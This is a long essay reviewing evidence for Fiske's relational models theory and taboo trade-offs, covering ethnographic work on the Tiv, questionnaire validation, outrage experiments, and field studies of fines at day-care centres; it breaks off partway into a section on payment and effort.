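Bohannan believed that colonial money ruined the Tiv system because anyone could now sell food in small amounts, save the proceeds, buy prestige goods and marry without the elders' help. In their introduction to *Money and the Morality of Exchange*, Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch (1989) argued that young men's access to wage work, rather than money itself, had upset the Tiv elders' order. They emphasised how much the meaning of money differs between cultures. In most societies, they thought, people accept that individuals pursue short-term gain, provided that it does not threaten the lasting order of family and community. In one fishing community in their book, men hand the money they earn from fish to women, who symbolically "cook" it so that it can serve long-term purposes. Customs like this count against a simple taboo on money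 and better fit the relational explanation, that people care about the relationship the money expresses.

The Tiv themselves adapted in a similar way, by fitting marriage payments into the old exchange relationship. The British banned exchange marriage at the urging of missionaries and allowed only marriages with a payment to the bride's family. According to the Tiv writer Akiga, whom Röschenthaler cites, families went on exchanging daughters but presented each exchange as two separate marriages, each with its own gifts.

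Jane Guyer (1992), in *"Peripheral Markets" and the purchase of museum collections in early colonial Equatorial Africa*, objects to the picture of fixed classes of goods that money suddenly disrupted. She wants to keep the idea of spheres but study them as boundaries that shift over time. By then, historians had documented at least three centuries of African commerce before colonial rule. Between 1851 and 1869, just five German and French companies shipped almost 36,000 tons of cowrie shells, about 14 billion shells, to Africa for use as currency. Even the Tiv's brass rods came from Europe, as Maurer notes. So the Tiv held their attitudes as people who had already dealt with prices.

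Guyer's own material is a list of what museum collectors bought in the Congo region in the first two decades of the twentieth century. They bought fishing nets, canoes, charms, houseposts and recordings of songs. They did not acquire offices, titles, dances, land or rights in people. This is roughly what one would expect if those things lay outside the market, but a museum has little use for something like a chief's title, so the collectors may not have tried to buy them.

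*Cattle, Currencies, and the Politics of Commensuration on a Colonial Frontier* quotes a later book in which Guyer argues that Africans often used money to exchange things that were "explicitly not the match of each other". If so, paying for something does not always imply that the payment equals its worth. An outsider who sees cattle or cash change hands at a wedding can't infer that anyone has put a price on the bride. Fiske and Tetlock make the same point about societies in which a family receives special hoes or spears when a daughter marries and later passes them on to obtain a bride of its own. In some societies, the amount is the same for every bride, which Fiske and Tetlock classify as equality matching.

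Hart also doubts that only societies with spheres of exchange refuse to compare goods. He writes that a British person would think you were crazy if you asked how many toilet rolls a BMW is worth or how many oranges would buy an education at Eton. Yet people have long bought all of these with money. The toilet rolls and the BMW both belong to market pricing, so people can find a comparison absurd even within a single model. Reluctance to compare yams with cattle is therefore not enough to show that the Tiv placed the two under different models. Their moral judgments are better evidence, because people are not usually ashamed of a comparison that is merely silly.

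### The same goods under different rules

The evidence that cultures assign goods differently is much stronger than the evidence for any particular order. Nineteenth-century West Africans would give brass rods for a wife but could not imagine selling a millet field, the reverse of most Europeans' attitudes today. The Tiv shared these attitudes with other West Africans. Röschenthaler reports that money could not buy Tiv land even in the 1950s, when land was becoming scarce and people had good reason to want a market in it.

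Hart tells a story, which Röschenthaler repeats, about a Ghanaian student who said that young men in Ghana commonly left a woman some money after a night together, as a gift and a sign of esteem. When he did this with a visiting American student, she was furious and asked whether he took her for a prostitute. Both knew what had happened and how much money he had left her, but they disagreed about what the money meant. This is only an anecdote, but it isolates the role of implementation rules better than most comparisons between whole societies.

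The Moose may freely buy funeral animals but may not sell them, which is evidence of an asymmetry. Fiske and Tetlock interpret the offering as an act of deference to the dead person, and partly of communal sharing. But their evidence that people enforce the rule is a single remembered case from Fiske's field notes, and the rule could be about ancestors rather than relational models. The Luo of East Africa similarly say that selling certain things raised on ancestral land, such as tobacco or the household's rooster, brings "bitter money". People may avoid such sales because they fear the dead, whatever kind of relationship they have with the dead.

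Fieldwork of this kind can show that rules differ between societies and that people treat the two directions of an exchange differently. It can't isolate the cause, because the Tiv, the Moose and Americans differ in far more than their implementation rules. Fiske and Tetlock make one prediction that ethnographers could test across many societies, that more trade-offs should be taboo where market pricing governs few areas of life. Testing it would take a broad sample of societies and coders who did not know the prediction, rather than a handful of cases that illustrate the theory well.

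### Do people's descriptions of their relationships fall into four kinds?

In 1999 the psychologist Nick Haslam and Fiske published the Modes of Relationships Questionnaire, which has 33 statements, eight or nine for each model. Participants list 40 people they deal with, then rate a random selection of these relationships on every statement. For example, "One of you is entitled to more than the other" is an authority ranking statement. If people use four models, someone who agrees with one authority ranking statement about a relationship should tend to agree with the others, and the 33 statements should form four clusters, or factors.

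For two decades the results were disappointing. Haslam and Fiske found that four correlated factors described the answers better than two dimensions did, but still fit very poorly. A study of 63 Portuguese participants also found a poor fit. Markus Vodosek used 22 of the statements and asked Americans about an ideal working group instead of their actual relationships. Yevgen Bogodistov and Anzhela Lizneva achieved a good fit among Ukrainian metalworkers, but only after dropping equality matching.

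In *Relational models theory: Validation and replication for four fundamental relationships*, Zakharin and Bates (2023) tried to find out what was wrong. The table compares their results with earlier ones on two common measures of fit. They wanted a comparative fit index of at least 0.95 and an error of approximation of at most 0.06.

| Study | Participants | Statements | Comparative fit index | Error of approximation |
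|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslam and Fiske, 1999 | 42 | 33 | – | 0.243 |
| Vodosek | 465 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Bogodistov and Lizneva (three factors) | 99 | 13 | 0.963 | 0.058 |
| Zakharin and Bates, study 1a | 347 | 33 | 0.738 | 0.08 |
| The same answers, best statements only | 347 | 12 | 0.943 | 0.06 |
| Study 1b, new participants | 135 | 12 | 0.902 | 0.086 |
| Study 2 | 617 | 20 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
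| Study 3, new participants | 615 | 20 | 0.955 | 0.043 |

In the first sample, a test of how many factors stood out from chance supported four. But eight statements were more closely tied to some other factor than to the one they were meant to measure, and ten were tied to more than one. Zakharin and Bates picked the twelve best statements, which came close to fitting four factors in the same data and then failed with new participants. For the second study they collected more data and used a program that removed the worst statements one at a time until the rest fitted. Twenty remained, five for each model. Zakharin and Bates also had to add a general factor that influenced all the answers, and a link between communal sharing and equality matching. This version fitted almost equally well in a third, independent sample. (The paper prints an identical chi-squared statistic for both samples,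 probably a copying error, but the other measures differ slightly.)

The replication is good evidence that these twenty statements measure four different things, but weaker evidence that people have exactly four models. The statements were written to express Fiske's four models, and the program kept the four factors fixed while it discarded whatever did not fit them. A fifth kind of relationship would not show up if no statement described it, and Zakharin and Bates accept that others may exist. All their participants lived in the United Kingdom, so the results do not show whether the models are universal.

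Communal sharing and equality matching were very closely related, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.80 in the two large samples. Treating them as a single factor made the fit worse, so Zakharin and Bates conclude that they are distinct but usually occur together. That is plausible, since friends who share freely also take turns paying for dinner. But the close correlation fits poorly with Fiske and Tetlock's order, which puts authority ranking between the two. In the British sample, people who scored higher on the general factor agreed more with the statements for communal sharing, equality matching and market pricing, but no more, or even less, with those for authority ranking.

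Zakharin and Bates questioned 447 of the participants again to find out what the general factor was. It was unrelated to authoritarian attitudes or a wish to make a good impression. It was higher for closer relationships, such as those with friends, but the type of relationship explained only about 6 per cent of the variation. These results do not refute the order, because the questionnaire measures which models people combine, not how offensive it is to swap one for another. But they also do not show the proposed distances in people's ordinary relationships.

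### Calling people by the wrong name

Questionnaires depend on how people choose to describe their relationships, whereas everyday slips are harder to control and so may reveal categories that people use without thinking. In *Confusing One Person with Another* (1991), Alan Fiske, Haslam and Susan Fiske collected three kinds of mistake: calling someone by another person's name, misremembering whom one had done something with, and doing something to or for the wrong person. People tended to mix up two people with whom they had the same kind of relationship under the four models. They also tended to mix up people of the same gender. In *Social Errors in Four Cultures* (1993), Alan Fiske reported broadly the same pattern among Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Vai participants (the Vai are a people of Liberia and Sierra Leone).

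Mistakes such as calling a colleague by another colleague's name are some of the best evidence that the models are part of how people think, because people don't make them on purpose. But people in similar relationships usually have other things in common. A father who calls one son by the other's name has a communal relationship with both, but he also sees them in the same house and calls them to the same meals, and any of these might explain his mistake. And since both sons would count as family under almost any classification, we can't infer from the mistake how many categories he has. To do that, we need to look at mistakes involving people whom a simpler theory would group together. For instance, if someone has a car pool and a regular plumber, we could test whether he confuses the people in the car pool with one another more often than with the plumber.

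### Reasons for there to be four

Maroussia Favre and Didier Sornette have looked for a reason why there should be exactly four models. They start with two parties, each of whom can do the same thing as the other, a different thing or nothing. *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (Favre and Sornette, 2016) summarises their earlier result that all possible relationships fall into six non-overlapping categories. They match four of these with Fiske's models. In the other two, which Fiske sets aside, one party uses the other as an object or the two do not interact.

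The result shows that Fiske's list is complete if the starting point is right. But deriving categories from possible actions does not establish that people think in them, and matching each category to a model takes some interpretation. For example, an officer commands and a soldier obeys, while a seller hands over goods and a buyer pays. In both pairs the two parties do different things, so authority and trade must differ in some other way, such as whether the parties could later swap roles.

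A different argument starts from the similarity between the models and scales of measurement. Each richer scale allows only some of the changes that the scale before it allowed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way matter loses symmetries as it goes from gas to liquid to solid, and asks whether the models might arise in the brain by a similar process instead of being encoded in the genes. That would explain why the models form a sequence but not why there are four of them, because ratio scales are not the strictest kind. Counting is stricter because it doesn't allow a change of units.

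The anthropologist Mary Douglas and her followers have a competing list of four ways of life: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. They distinguish these by how strongly people belong to groups and how far fixed roles constrain them. Several researchers tried to match these ways of life to Fiske's models, with only partial success. Favre and Sornette conclude that every way of life can use all four models, each in its own manner. If they are right, knowing that a society is individualist, for example, would not be enough to predict which model its members apply to a kidney.

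### Are two kinds of relationship enough?

Margaret Clark and Judson Mills proposed a simpler division of relationships into two kinds. In communal relationships, people give what the other needs, and in exchange relationships, they give in return for something comparable. In a 1979 experiment, unmarried male students helped an attractive woman with a task. She thanked all of them and gave some a point in return. Men who had reason to hope for a friendship with her liked her less if she repaid them, while men who believed she was married liked her more if she did. Repayment can therefore reduce liking even when it involves nothing sacred and no money. Nobody was outraged, however, and a man who hoped for a friendship could have taken the repayment as a sign that she did not want one.

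This division covers many of the standard examples of taboo trade-offs, such as selling a child or asking one's mother to itemise Thanksgiving dinner, but it has trouble with relationships that are neither communal nor based on exchange. People are outraged when a soldier stops obeying because he feels underpaid, though an army is not a communal relationship. Vote-buying is an even clearer case, because people object strongly to it even though elections rest on equality matching, which Clark and Mills would have to count as a form of exchange.

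A division between market pricing and the other three models works better. It covers the child, the soldier and the vote, and it needs no theory of how the other three models differ. It also fits United States law, which forbids the sale of kidneys but permits paired exchange, in which two patients whose own donors are not a match swap donors. Clark and Mills's division gives no reason to treat the swap and the sale differently, since both are exchanges. But the law may also reflect a fear that poor people would sell their kidneys, and that concern does not arise in a swap, where each side gives and receives a kidney.

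Fiske and Tetlock need all four models mainly to explain milder offences and differences of degree. They say that most mismatches among the three models other than Market Pricing, such as kissing the president, are hardly outrageous. The exceptions are swaps without a price, such as an eye for a kidney or a professional favour for sex. A division into market and non-market would explain the outrage as well as four models do, unless people judge such swaps worse than ordinary bad manners but less bad than a sale.

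## Experiments that change the relationship and measure outrage

Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 that taboo trade-offs do cause outrage, but they did not vary the relationship. Several other studies did.

### The hospital director who hesitated

For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The researchers used answers to policy questions to identify 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. They rated how angry each purchase made them, and judged whether it should be banned and whether a person who would permit it was cruel, irrational or crazy. To measure whether people want to punish those who fail to punish others, the researchers also asked the students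 to judge a student politician who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights.

The answers were correlated, so the researchers combined them into a single outrage score. On a seven-point scale, the score averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either. The students took part between 1991 and 1994, and the pilot research of 1996 had the same political pattern, so the two may report the same data and should probably not count as separate confirmations.

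The nine taboo purchases covered all three non-market models. The researchers interpreted caring for children as communal, military service as based on authority, and voting as based on equality. But they reported a single score for all nine purchases, so the results don't show whether people judged selling a child to be worse than selling a vote. The taboo and routine purchases also differed in familiarity and in how much harm they might do.

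In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of the story about Robert, the hospital director, and Johnny, the boy who needs a liver. The versions differed in whether Robert faced a taboo or a tragic choice, which option he took, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The table gives the average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

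| What Robert weighs | What he chooses | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against money | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny's life against money | Other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert saved Johnny and gave up the money, people were more than twice as outraged if he had thought about it for a long time. When he had to choose between two boys, people thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. The researchers had predicted both results from the idea that "to compare is to destroy". On their account, the longer Robert compares a child's life with money, the more he damages the value of that life, whereas taking a long time to choose between two lives shows respect for both.

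Observers might also just be judging Robert's character. If someone finds a wallet and takes an hour to decide whether to return it, people will think less of him than if he returns it at once, though he has not put a price on anything sacred. When neither option is clearly right, a quick decision looks careless. This would explain both halves of the table without referring to relationships. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier, because people often refuse to trade them off at all. If so, Robert's difficulty is good evidence that Johnny's life is not sacred to him.

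### Do people feel tainted?

Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel contaminated, so they look for a way to reaffirm their values. They call this moral cleansing. In the first experiment, they asked students to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half the students answered before judging the list of purchases and half answered afterwards. Liberals' average willingness to volunteer was 4.35 out of 7 in the group that answered before and 5.68 in the group that answered afterwards. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the idea of selling adoption rights, or to Marxists, who were keen to fight the measure either way.

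In the second experiment, participants could volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. They were most willing, at about 5.3, after reading that Robert had thought for a long time about Johnny and the money, whichever he chose. When Robert hesitated and then saved Johnny, people were only mildly outraged, but they were about as willing to volunteer as if he had let the boy die. The researchers suggest that Robert's hesitation left people uneasy about what he might do next time.

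They admit that people may have had a more practical motive. A student who has read about a series of outrageous sales may think that supporters of such sales are gaining ground, and one who has read about a boy who needs an expensive liver transplant may conclude that hospitals need more organs. Both would then volunteer in order to solve a problem, without feeling tainted.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that people can react in much the same way when nobody has applied the wrong relational model. In one, 199 students read about an executive who sells home insurance, which is already a market good. Liberals were especially outraged when he refused to sell in high-risk towns that they knew were mostly Black. In another, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject what-if stories about the Bible, such as one in which Jesus would have had a different personality if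 Joseph had left Mary. They too engaged in moral cleansing after considering these stories. The executive arguably violated equality between races, but it is hard to see which relationship someone breaches by speculating about Joseph. The outrage and cleansing that Tetlock and colleagues measured are therefore signs that people think someone has threatened a sacred value, whether or not there is a relational mismatch.

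### The same object from four kinds of relationship

McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel (2003), in *The Limits of Fungibility*, came much closer to properly testing the theory. In four experiments, they asked people about offers to buy objects and varied the relationship through which the owner had acquired them. People treated the offer as routine if the owner had acquired the object in a market relationship. If it came from a relationship of communal sharing, authority ranking or equality matching, the same offer distressed them and they named erratic, high prices.

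This is better evidence than the story about Robert, because only the object's history changed. Nobody dies, the sale is legal, and the object is not sacred in itself. The erratic prices also fit the idea that people had to invent an exchange rate. The relationship behind a sum of money also affected how people were willing to spend it.

But an object's history also affects how fond its owner is of it. People may ask a lot for a present from their mother because it reminds them of her, and since some people are more sentimental than others, their prices would vary widely even if everyone knew exactly what the present was worth to them. In another of the experiments, which involved an estate auction, people bid most for a close relative's possessions and least for a stranger's, which the researchers explained by the wish for a memento. People who want mementos may be upset by an offer to buy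 one because they would miss the object, not because the offer is an affront to the relationship.

The differences among the non-market relationships favour this simpler explanation. Fiske and Tetlock's order implies that an offer to buy something acquired through authority ranking should be more upsetting than an offer to buy something acquired through equality matching. McGraw and colleagues, however, found stronger effects for equality matching. This result fits a different order proposed by Haslam, who ranks the relationships by warmth, with communal sharing first, then equality matching, authority ranking and market pricing. It also fits the idea that people care more about a present from a friend than about one from a boss.

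### The pen, the watch and the roommate

*Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (McGraw and Tetlock, 2005) reports four more studies, all using hypothetical scenarios. In the first, participants judged what a man called John should do when he received an offer for a pen. When the offer crossed a boundary between relationships, a substantial share of participants thought he should not sell at any price. The second study was about a watch at a yard sale. Compared with people who imagined a market relationship, those who imagined dealing with a close family friend said they would charge less as sellers and expected to pay less as buyers. They also agreed less that they wanted to make as much profit as possible.

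Johar argues in *The Price of Friendship*, a commentary on these studies, that the scenarios leave out how people in real life would ask why the other person is behaving this way. If a close friend is selling a watch in the yard, a buyer may suspect that she needs money and offer her more than he would offer a stranger. He might also pay a friend more for a used car because he trusts her account of its condition. In both cases the friendship raises the price he would pay, the reverse of what people said about the watch. Motives are also unclear in the estate auction, where people may have bid high to help a relative's family.

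Johar also objects that a short scenario contains little besides the relationship, so participants can easily guess which norm to apply. Asking what John *should* do invites them to act as moral philosophers. People sell objects of sentimental value on eBay every day, so they may be less strict when they own the object and could use the money. The next section covers whether people keep to these norms when they deal with real money.

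The study about a roommate supports this to some extent. Participants considered a roommate's request for a favour, with an offer in return that the researchers framed as market pricing, equality matching or disguised market pricing. The plain market offer confused people the most, as the theory predicts, but they were as willing to accept it as the equality-matching offer. Only the disguised market offer was more acceptable. So people may find a mismatch strange and still accept it. This is further evidence that confusion does not explain outrage, and it gives some reason to distrust studies that measure only people's stated opinions of an offer.

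The last study concerned the favours that President Clinton's administration gave to major campaign donors, some of whom spent a night in the White House's Lincoln Bedroom. Selling such favours would be a taboo trade-off. The researchers told participants that friends were returning favours to friends, which is an equality-matching relationship. This reduced outrage in general, but not among people who already disliked Clinton. An advantage of the study is that it varied only the description, since the donors gave the same money and received the same favours in either case. But as Johar points out, it does not show whether Clinton's opponents ignored the description, disbelieved it or thought it a poor excuse. The result fits the relational explanation of outrage if they disbelieved the description, because they still saw a sale. But if they believed it and were still outraged, then people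 they dislike can offend them without a mismatch.

Johar suggests other reasons why people might follow these norms, such as wanting to feel good about themselves or expecting to need the friend's goodwill later. She proposes a test using the yard sale again, in which the seller knows that the buyer is his friend, but the friend doesn't know whose watch it is. A seller who wants to be a good friend would still ask for less. If he charges his friend the full price, he probably gives discounts to be seen as a friend. She also suggests keeping the relationship constant and changing the norms attached to it, for example by comparing cultures. That would test the role of implementation rules more directly than any of these four studies.

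### Churches, credit unions and outsourced prayers

To avoid circular reasoning in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) asked some people what kind of relationship they expected and others how they reacted. In a preliminary survey, all 20 participants said a church's priorities should be based on cooperation and relationships, but only 15 per cent said so of a credit union. Another 16 students rated nine ways of attracting and keeping members as more communal or more commercial, without knowing which organisation would use them. Finally, 32 students judged how acceptable each method would be for either a church or a credit union.

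The students found free child care almost equally acceptable for the church (5.82 out of 7) and the credit union (5.67). Rebranding, the most commercial method, scored 3.47 for the church and 5.53 for the credit union. How commercial the method was had a statistically significant effect on its acceptability for the church but not for the credit union. The theory predicts this pattern, and the researchers had measured the expected relationship separately. A general dislike of marketing could not explain the pattern. But the samples were tiny, and the reactions were mild. In a follow-up, 53 students rated how bothersome they found a church's rebranding, and the average was 4.21 out of 7, close to neutral.

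In their next study, the researchers changed people's view of the relationship while keeping the transaction the same. American Catholics can ask a priest to dedicate a Mass to someone who is ill or has died, and customarily donate about $20. Some American churches have too few priests to meet the demand, so they send requests to priests in India along with part of the donation. The researchers told 101 students about this practice. One group also read a communal justification, that everyone belongs to God's community and "it does not matter to God who says the Mass". A second group read that the church was matching supply with demand and maximising prayers and revenue. A third group got no justification.

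Distress averaged 2.81 out of 7 with the communal justification, 3.78 with the market justification and 4.00 with none, although the priests, prayers and money were identical in every version. The market result helps to rule out the explanation that people were upset only because they suspected the church of greed. If that were the reason, an open reference to revenue should have upset them more, but it made no significant difference. However, the basic description already said that demand was too high and the supply of priests too low, so everyone had read some market language before any justification.

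However, besides changing the relationship, the communal justification included an assurance that a Mass said in India counts as much as one said at home. This would reassure anyone who feared that the sick relative would get an inferior prayer, whatever they thought about markets. A better comparison would have given the same assurance in market terms, for example by saying that the Indian priests provide a service of equal quality.

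To check that the students were really distressed, and not just giving the answers they thought they should, McGraw and colleagues borrowed a measure from research on whether guilt makes people want to wash. In a supposedly unrelated survey, the students rated cleaning products, such as soap and toothpaste, and other products, such as batteries and juice. Students who had read the market justification or no justification preferred the cleaning products by 0.83 points, compared with 0.35 for those who had read the communal justification. This result adds little to the case because the difference only just reached statistical significance, after the researchers had pooled two of the three groups, and measures of this kind have a weak replication record.

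A further study repeated the comparison with 193 students who had to remember an eight-digit number as they read. When the number was easy (eight identical digits), distress was 3.08 with the communal justification and 3.69 with the market one. When it was hard, the gap widened, with distress at 2.63 and 4.13. The researchers conclude that people readily accept a justification when they are too busy to question it. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this widening, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to about 0.04, so the evidence is much weaker than reported. The difference between the two justifications did recur, which makes it one of the more dependable results in this series.

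### Drug prices

Most people know that drug companies exist to make money, but in a survey of 1,975 adults by McGraw and colleagues, 86 per cent said that medicine should be priced according to need. Since 56 per cent said the same about software, the contrast between the two industries is less clear than the one between a church and a credit union.

In one study, 89 students rated it less acceptable for a drug company (3.86) than for a software company (4.87) to base prices on what the product was worth to customers. In a larger follow-up, 863 adults read that a drug company was considering either this policy or cheaper drugs for poor patients. The first bothered them much more (4.97 versus 2.65), and made them more likely to say they would complain about the company or ask their doctor for a generic drug. The follow-up provides little evidence about relational models, because a simple preference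 for cheaper medicine could also explain the result.

The next two studies are more informative because the price rise stayed the same and only the stated reason for it varied. A company had lost $50 million developing a failed product and wanted to recover the money by charging more for a popular one. It gave either a communal reason (the money would fund research that benefits everyone) or a profit reason (the money would go to record profits that benefit investors). Among 242 adults, distress at a higher drug price was 4.61 with the communal reason and 5.56 with the profit reason. For software, it was 4.53 with both. In a similar study of 237 students, the communal reason reduced distress at a higher price for a cholesterol drug from 4.53 to 3.47, but made no difference for an anti-wrinkle drug. The researchers had checked beforehand that students were more likely to want need-based prices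 for the cholesterol drug (62 per cent) than for the anti-wrinkle drug (28 per cent).

McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that a communal justification may make a company seem warm and caring, but reply that the software company should then have benefited too. This is a fair reply to the claim that people simply like kind companies, but it works less well if people care about a company's motives mainly when it has power over their health. A patient can go without wrinkle cream but perhaps not without a cholesterol drug, so greed matters more in the second case. The products that people assign to communal sharing in these studies are also the ones they need most, and no comparison separates need from communal sharing. The researchers would have to test something vital that people consider an ordinary market good, or something trivial that they consider communal.

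In the final study, 158 adults first did a short writing exercise. Half planned how to persuade a busy friend to give up a weekend to help them, which was meant to make them alert to persuasion. The others did a neutral exercise, planning how to avoid disturbing a friend who was working. Everyone then read about the drug company's price rise, with either a communal or a market reason for it. After the neutral exercise, distress was 4.97 with the communal reason and 5.86 with the market one. After the persuasion exercise, the difference disappeared, with scores of 5.29 and 5.21.

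The relational explanation is that suspicious readers no longer believed the company was acting communally, so the communal reason no longer reduced their distress. But distress with the market reason also fell, from 5.86 to 5.21, although it described the same relationship as before. The researchers suspect that people credited the company with being honest about its profits. If so, at least part of the distress depends on how sincere people think the company is, and the justifications in the earlier studies may also have worked by changing perceived sincerity.

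### All twelve moves

Most of these studies compare only communal sharing with market pricing, so they can't test the theory's predictions about distance and direction. Poulson's (1999) doctoral dissertation, *Discord in Relational Models as a Source of Interpersonal Conflict*, includes scenarios for every combination of the model one person expects and the model another applies. In twelve of the sixteen combinations the models differ, and in the other four both people use the same model but disagree about how to apply it.

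In a preliminary study, 53 students reacted more negatively to conflicts between models than within them, as predicted. But the worst of the four scenarios was about a patient denied emergency treatment for being unable to pay, which is terrible under any model. When 14 other people rated just the outcomes, without the relationships, their ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the reactions to the full scenarios, so the relationship seemed to explain almost nothing. The story about Robert and the studies of drug prices may have a similar problem, since neither measures how bad people think the outcomes are in themselves.

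Before the main study, Poulson had people rate many outcomes and kept those that were moderately and about equally bad. In one scenario, the members of a group project expect to vote on decisions, but one of them claims to be a natural leader and tells everybody what to do. In the main study, 199 students rated how upset, hostile and critical such scenarios made them feel. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

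| Model expected | Communal sharing applied | Authority ranking applied | Equality matching applied | Market pricing applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | 3.64 | 3.39 | 2.57 | 3.10 |
| Authority ranking | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.41 | 2.85 |
| Equality matching | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.64 |
| Market pricing | 3.49 | 3.33 | 2.56 | 3.15 |

These results are mostly bad for the theory. Students reacted slightly more negatively when both people used the same model (3.10) than when they used different ones (2.91). They also reacted more negatively to moves away from market pricing (3.00) than to moves towards it (2.82), the opposite of what Fiske and Tetlock predicted. With Haslam's order, the direction made no difference. Distance predicted reactions better, since three-step moves averaged 3.30 and shorter ones about 2.8. But only two moves were three steps long, and the one that drew the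 more negative reaction was from market pricing to communal sharing, which Fiske and Tetlock thought might even seem nice. The move from communal sharing to market pricing, which should have been the worst, was only the fourth worst of the twelve.

Part of the reason is the design of the scenarios. Every outcome had to be bad, so communal sharing often meant being excluded from a group, whereas Fiske and Tetlock had in mind people who are unexpectedly included. People dislike being excluded, which may explain the high scores in the first column.

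Poulson then tried to make the scenarios more uniform in a third study. The 132 participants read about either a student whose parents refuse to pay for textbooks or a couple choosing a flat. The outcome was always the same, and only the expected and applied models varied. Neither the distance between the models nor a mismatch as such had a significant effect, and moves away from market pricing again scored slightly higher. But participants found the sixteen similar stories confusing and tedious, and many admitted answering carelessly. Confused or careless answers could easily have hidden a real effect, so this study is weak evidence for or against the theory.

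In the dissertation, when the outcomes were equally bad and nothing sacred was at stake, a mismatch between models upset people no more than an ordinary disagreement within a single model. These results count against the broader idea that people get upset whenever someone applies the wrong model. They do not refute the prediction about taboo trade-offs, because none of the conflicts involved buying a child, a vote or an organ.

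## What happens when real money enters a relationship

Johar suspected that people are less strict about mixing friendship with money when they stand to gain from it. One way to test this is to observe what people do when someone adds a payment or a fine to a relationship that has worked without one.

### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known case, a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with their children. The contract did not say what would happen to latecomers. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without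 explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

On the relational reading, parents at first saw the teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness, which they should not abuse. The fine turned that kindness into a service, which they felt free to buy as often as they liked. The service was also cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In Fiske's terms, market pricing replaced communal sharing or equality matching. Gneezy and Rustichini do not use his models, but they describe a similar change in social norms.

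Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve relationships. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and for all they knew the centre might expel their child. Once it announced a small fine, they could infer that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, but this one more easily explains why parents kept coming late after the fine ended. They had learned that the owner was lenient, so they had no reason to become punctual again. If the fine had instead turned a kindness into a paid service, removing it might have turned the service back into a kindness. To explain why that didn't happen, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". Lateness also rose slowly over several weeks after the fine began, which looks like parents testing how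 much they could get away with.

Neither explanation involves outrage. The researchers counted arrivals without asking anyone how they felt, but the parents evidently tolerated the fine and made use of it. The teachers had more reason to be angry, since the money went to the owner. If the relational reading is right, market terms can change what people think they owe each other without offending anyone.

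*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat of the study with ten centres. Late pick-ups rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and this time they rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

A French city got the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* ("The making of a sanction"; Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month to 96, after Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. The study had no control group, and its estimate for 2012 is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records. Staff may also have recorded lateness less carefully before they had to bill for it, in which case the true fall was larger.

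The city's fine differed from the one in Haifa in several ways. It rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour. Parents had helped design it over a year, and the city's announcements stressed the inconvenience to staff more than the cost. The city also warned that it could exclude the children of persistent latecomers. The appeal to respect for the staff could support the relational reading, but the threat of exclusion could support the other, since it left parents unsure of the worst that could happen. A simpler possibility is that the French fine was big enough to work. Two parents on the minimum wage would pay €12 for an hour's delay, more than either of them earned in that time.

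*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) turned the Haifa study into an online survey to separate the explanations. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their original answers once it was removed. The relational reading requires the fine to change how people judge lateness morally, but the survey found no sign of this. However, people may be bad at predicting their own lateness, so the survey is weaker evidence than the two field studies in Haifa.

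### Working for nothing, for little and for chocolate

Small rewards can backfire, just as small fines can. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, people who were promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were offered no payment per answer.

In *Effort for Payment*, Heyman and Ariely (2004) used Fiske's theory to explain how payment affects effort. They called market pricing the "money market" and grouped the other three models as the "social market". They argued that people in a money market work harder the more they get, while people in a social market do their best to help whatever they get. They thought any mention of money puts people in a money market, so a small payment should produce less effort than no payment, but a small present should not reduce effort.

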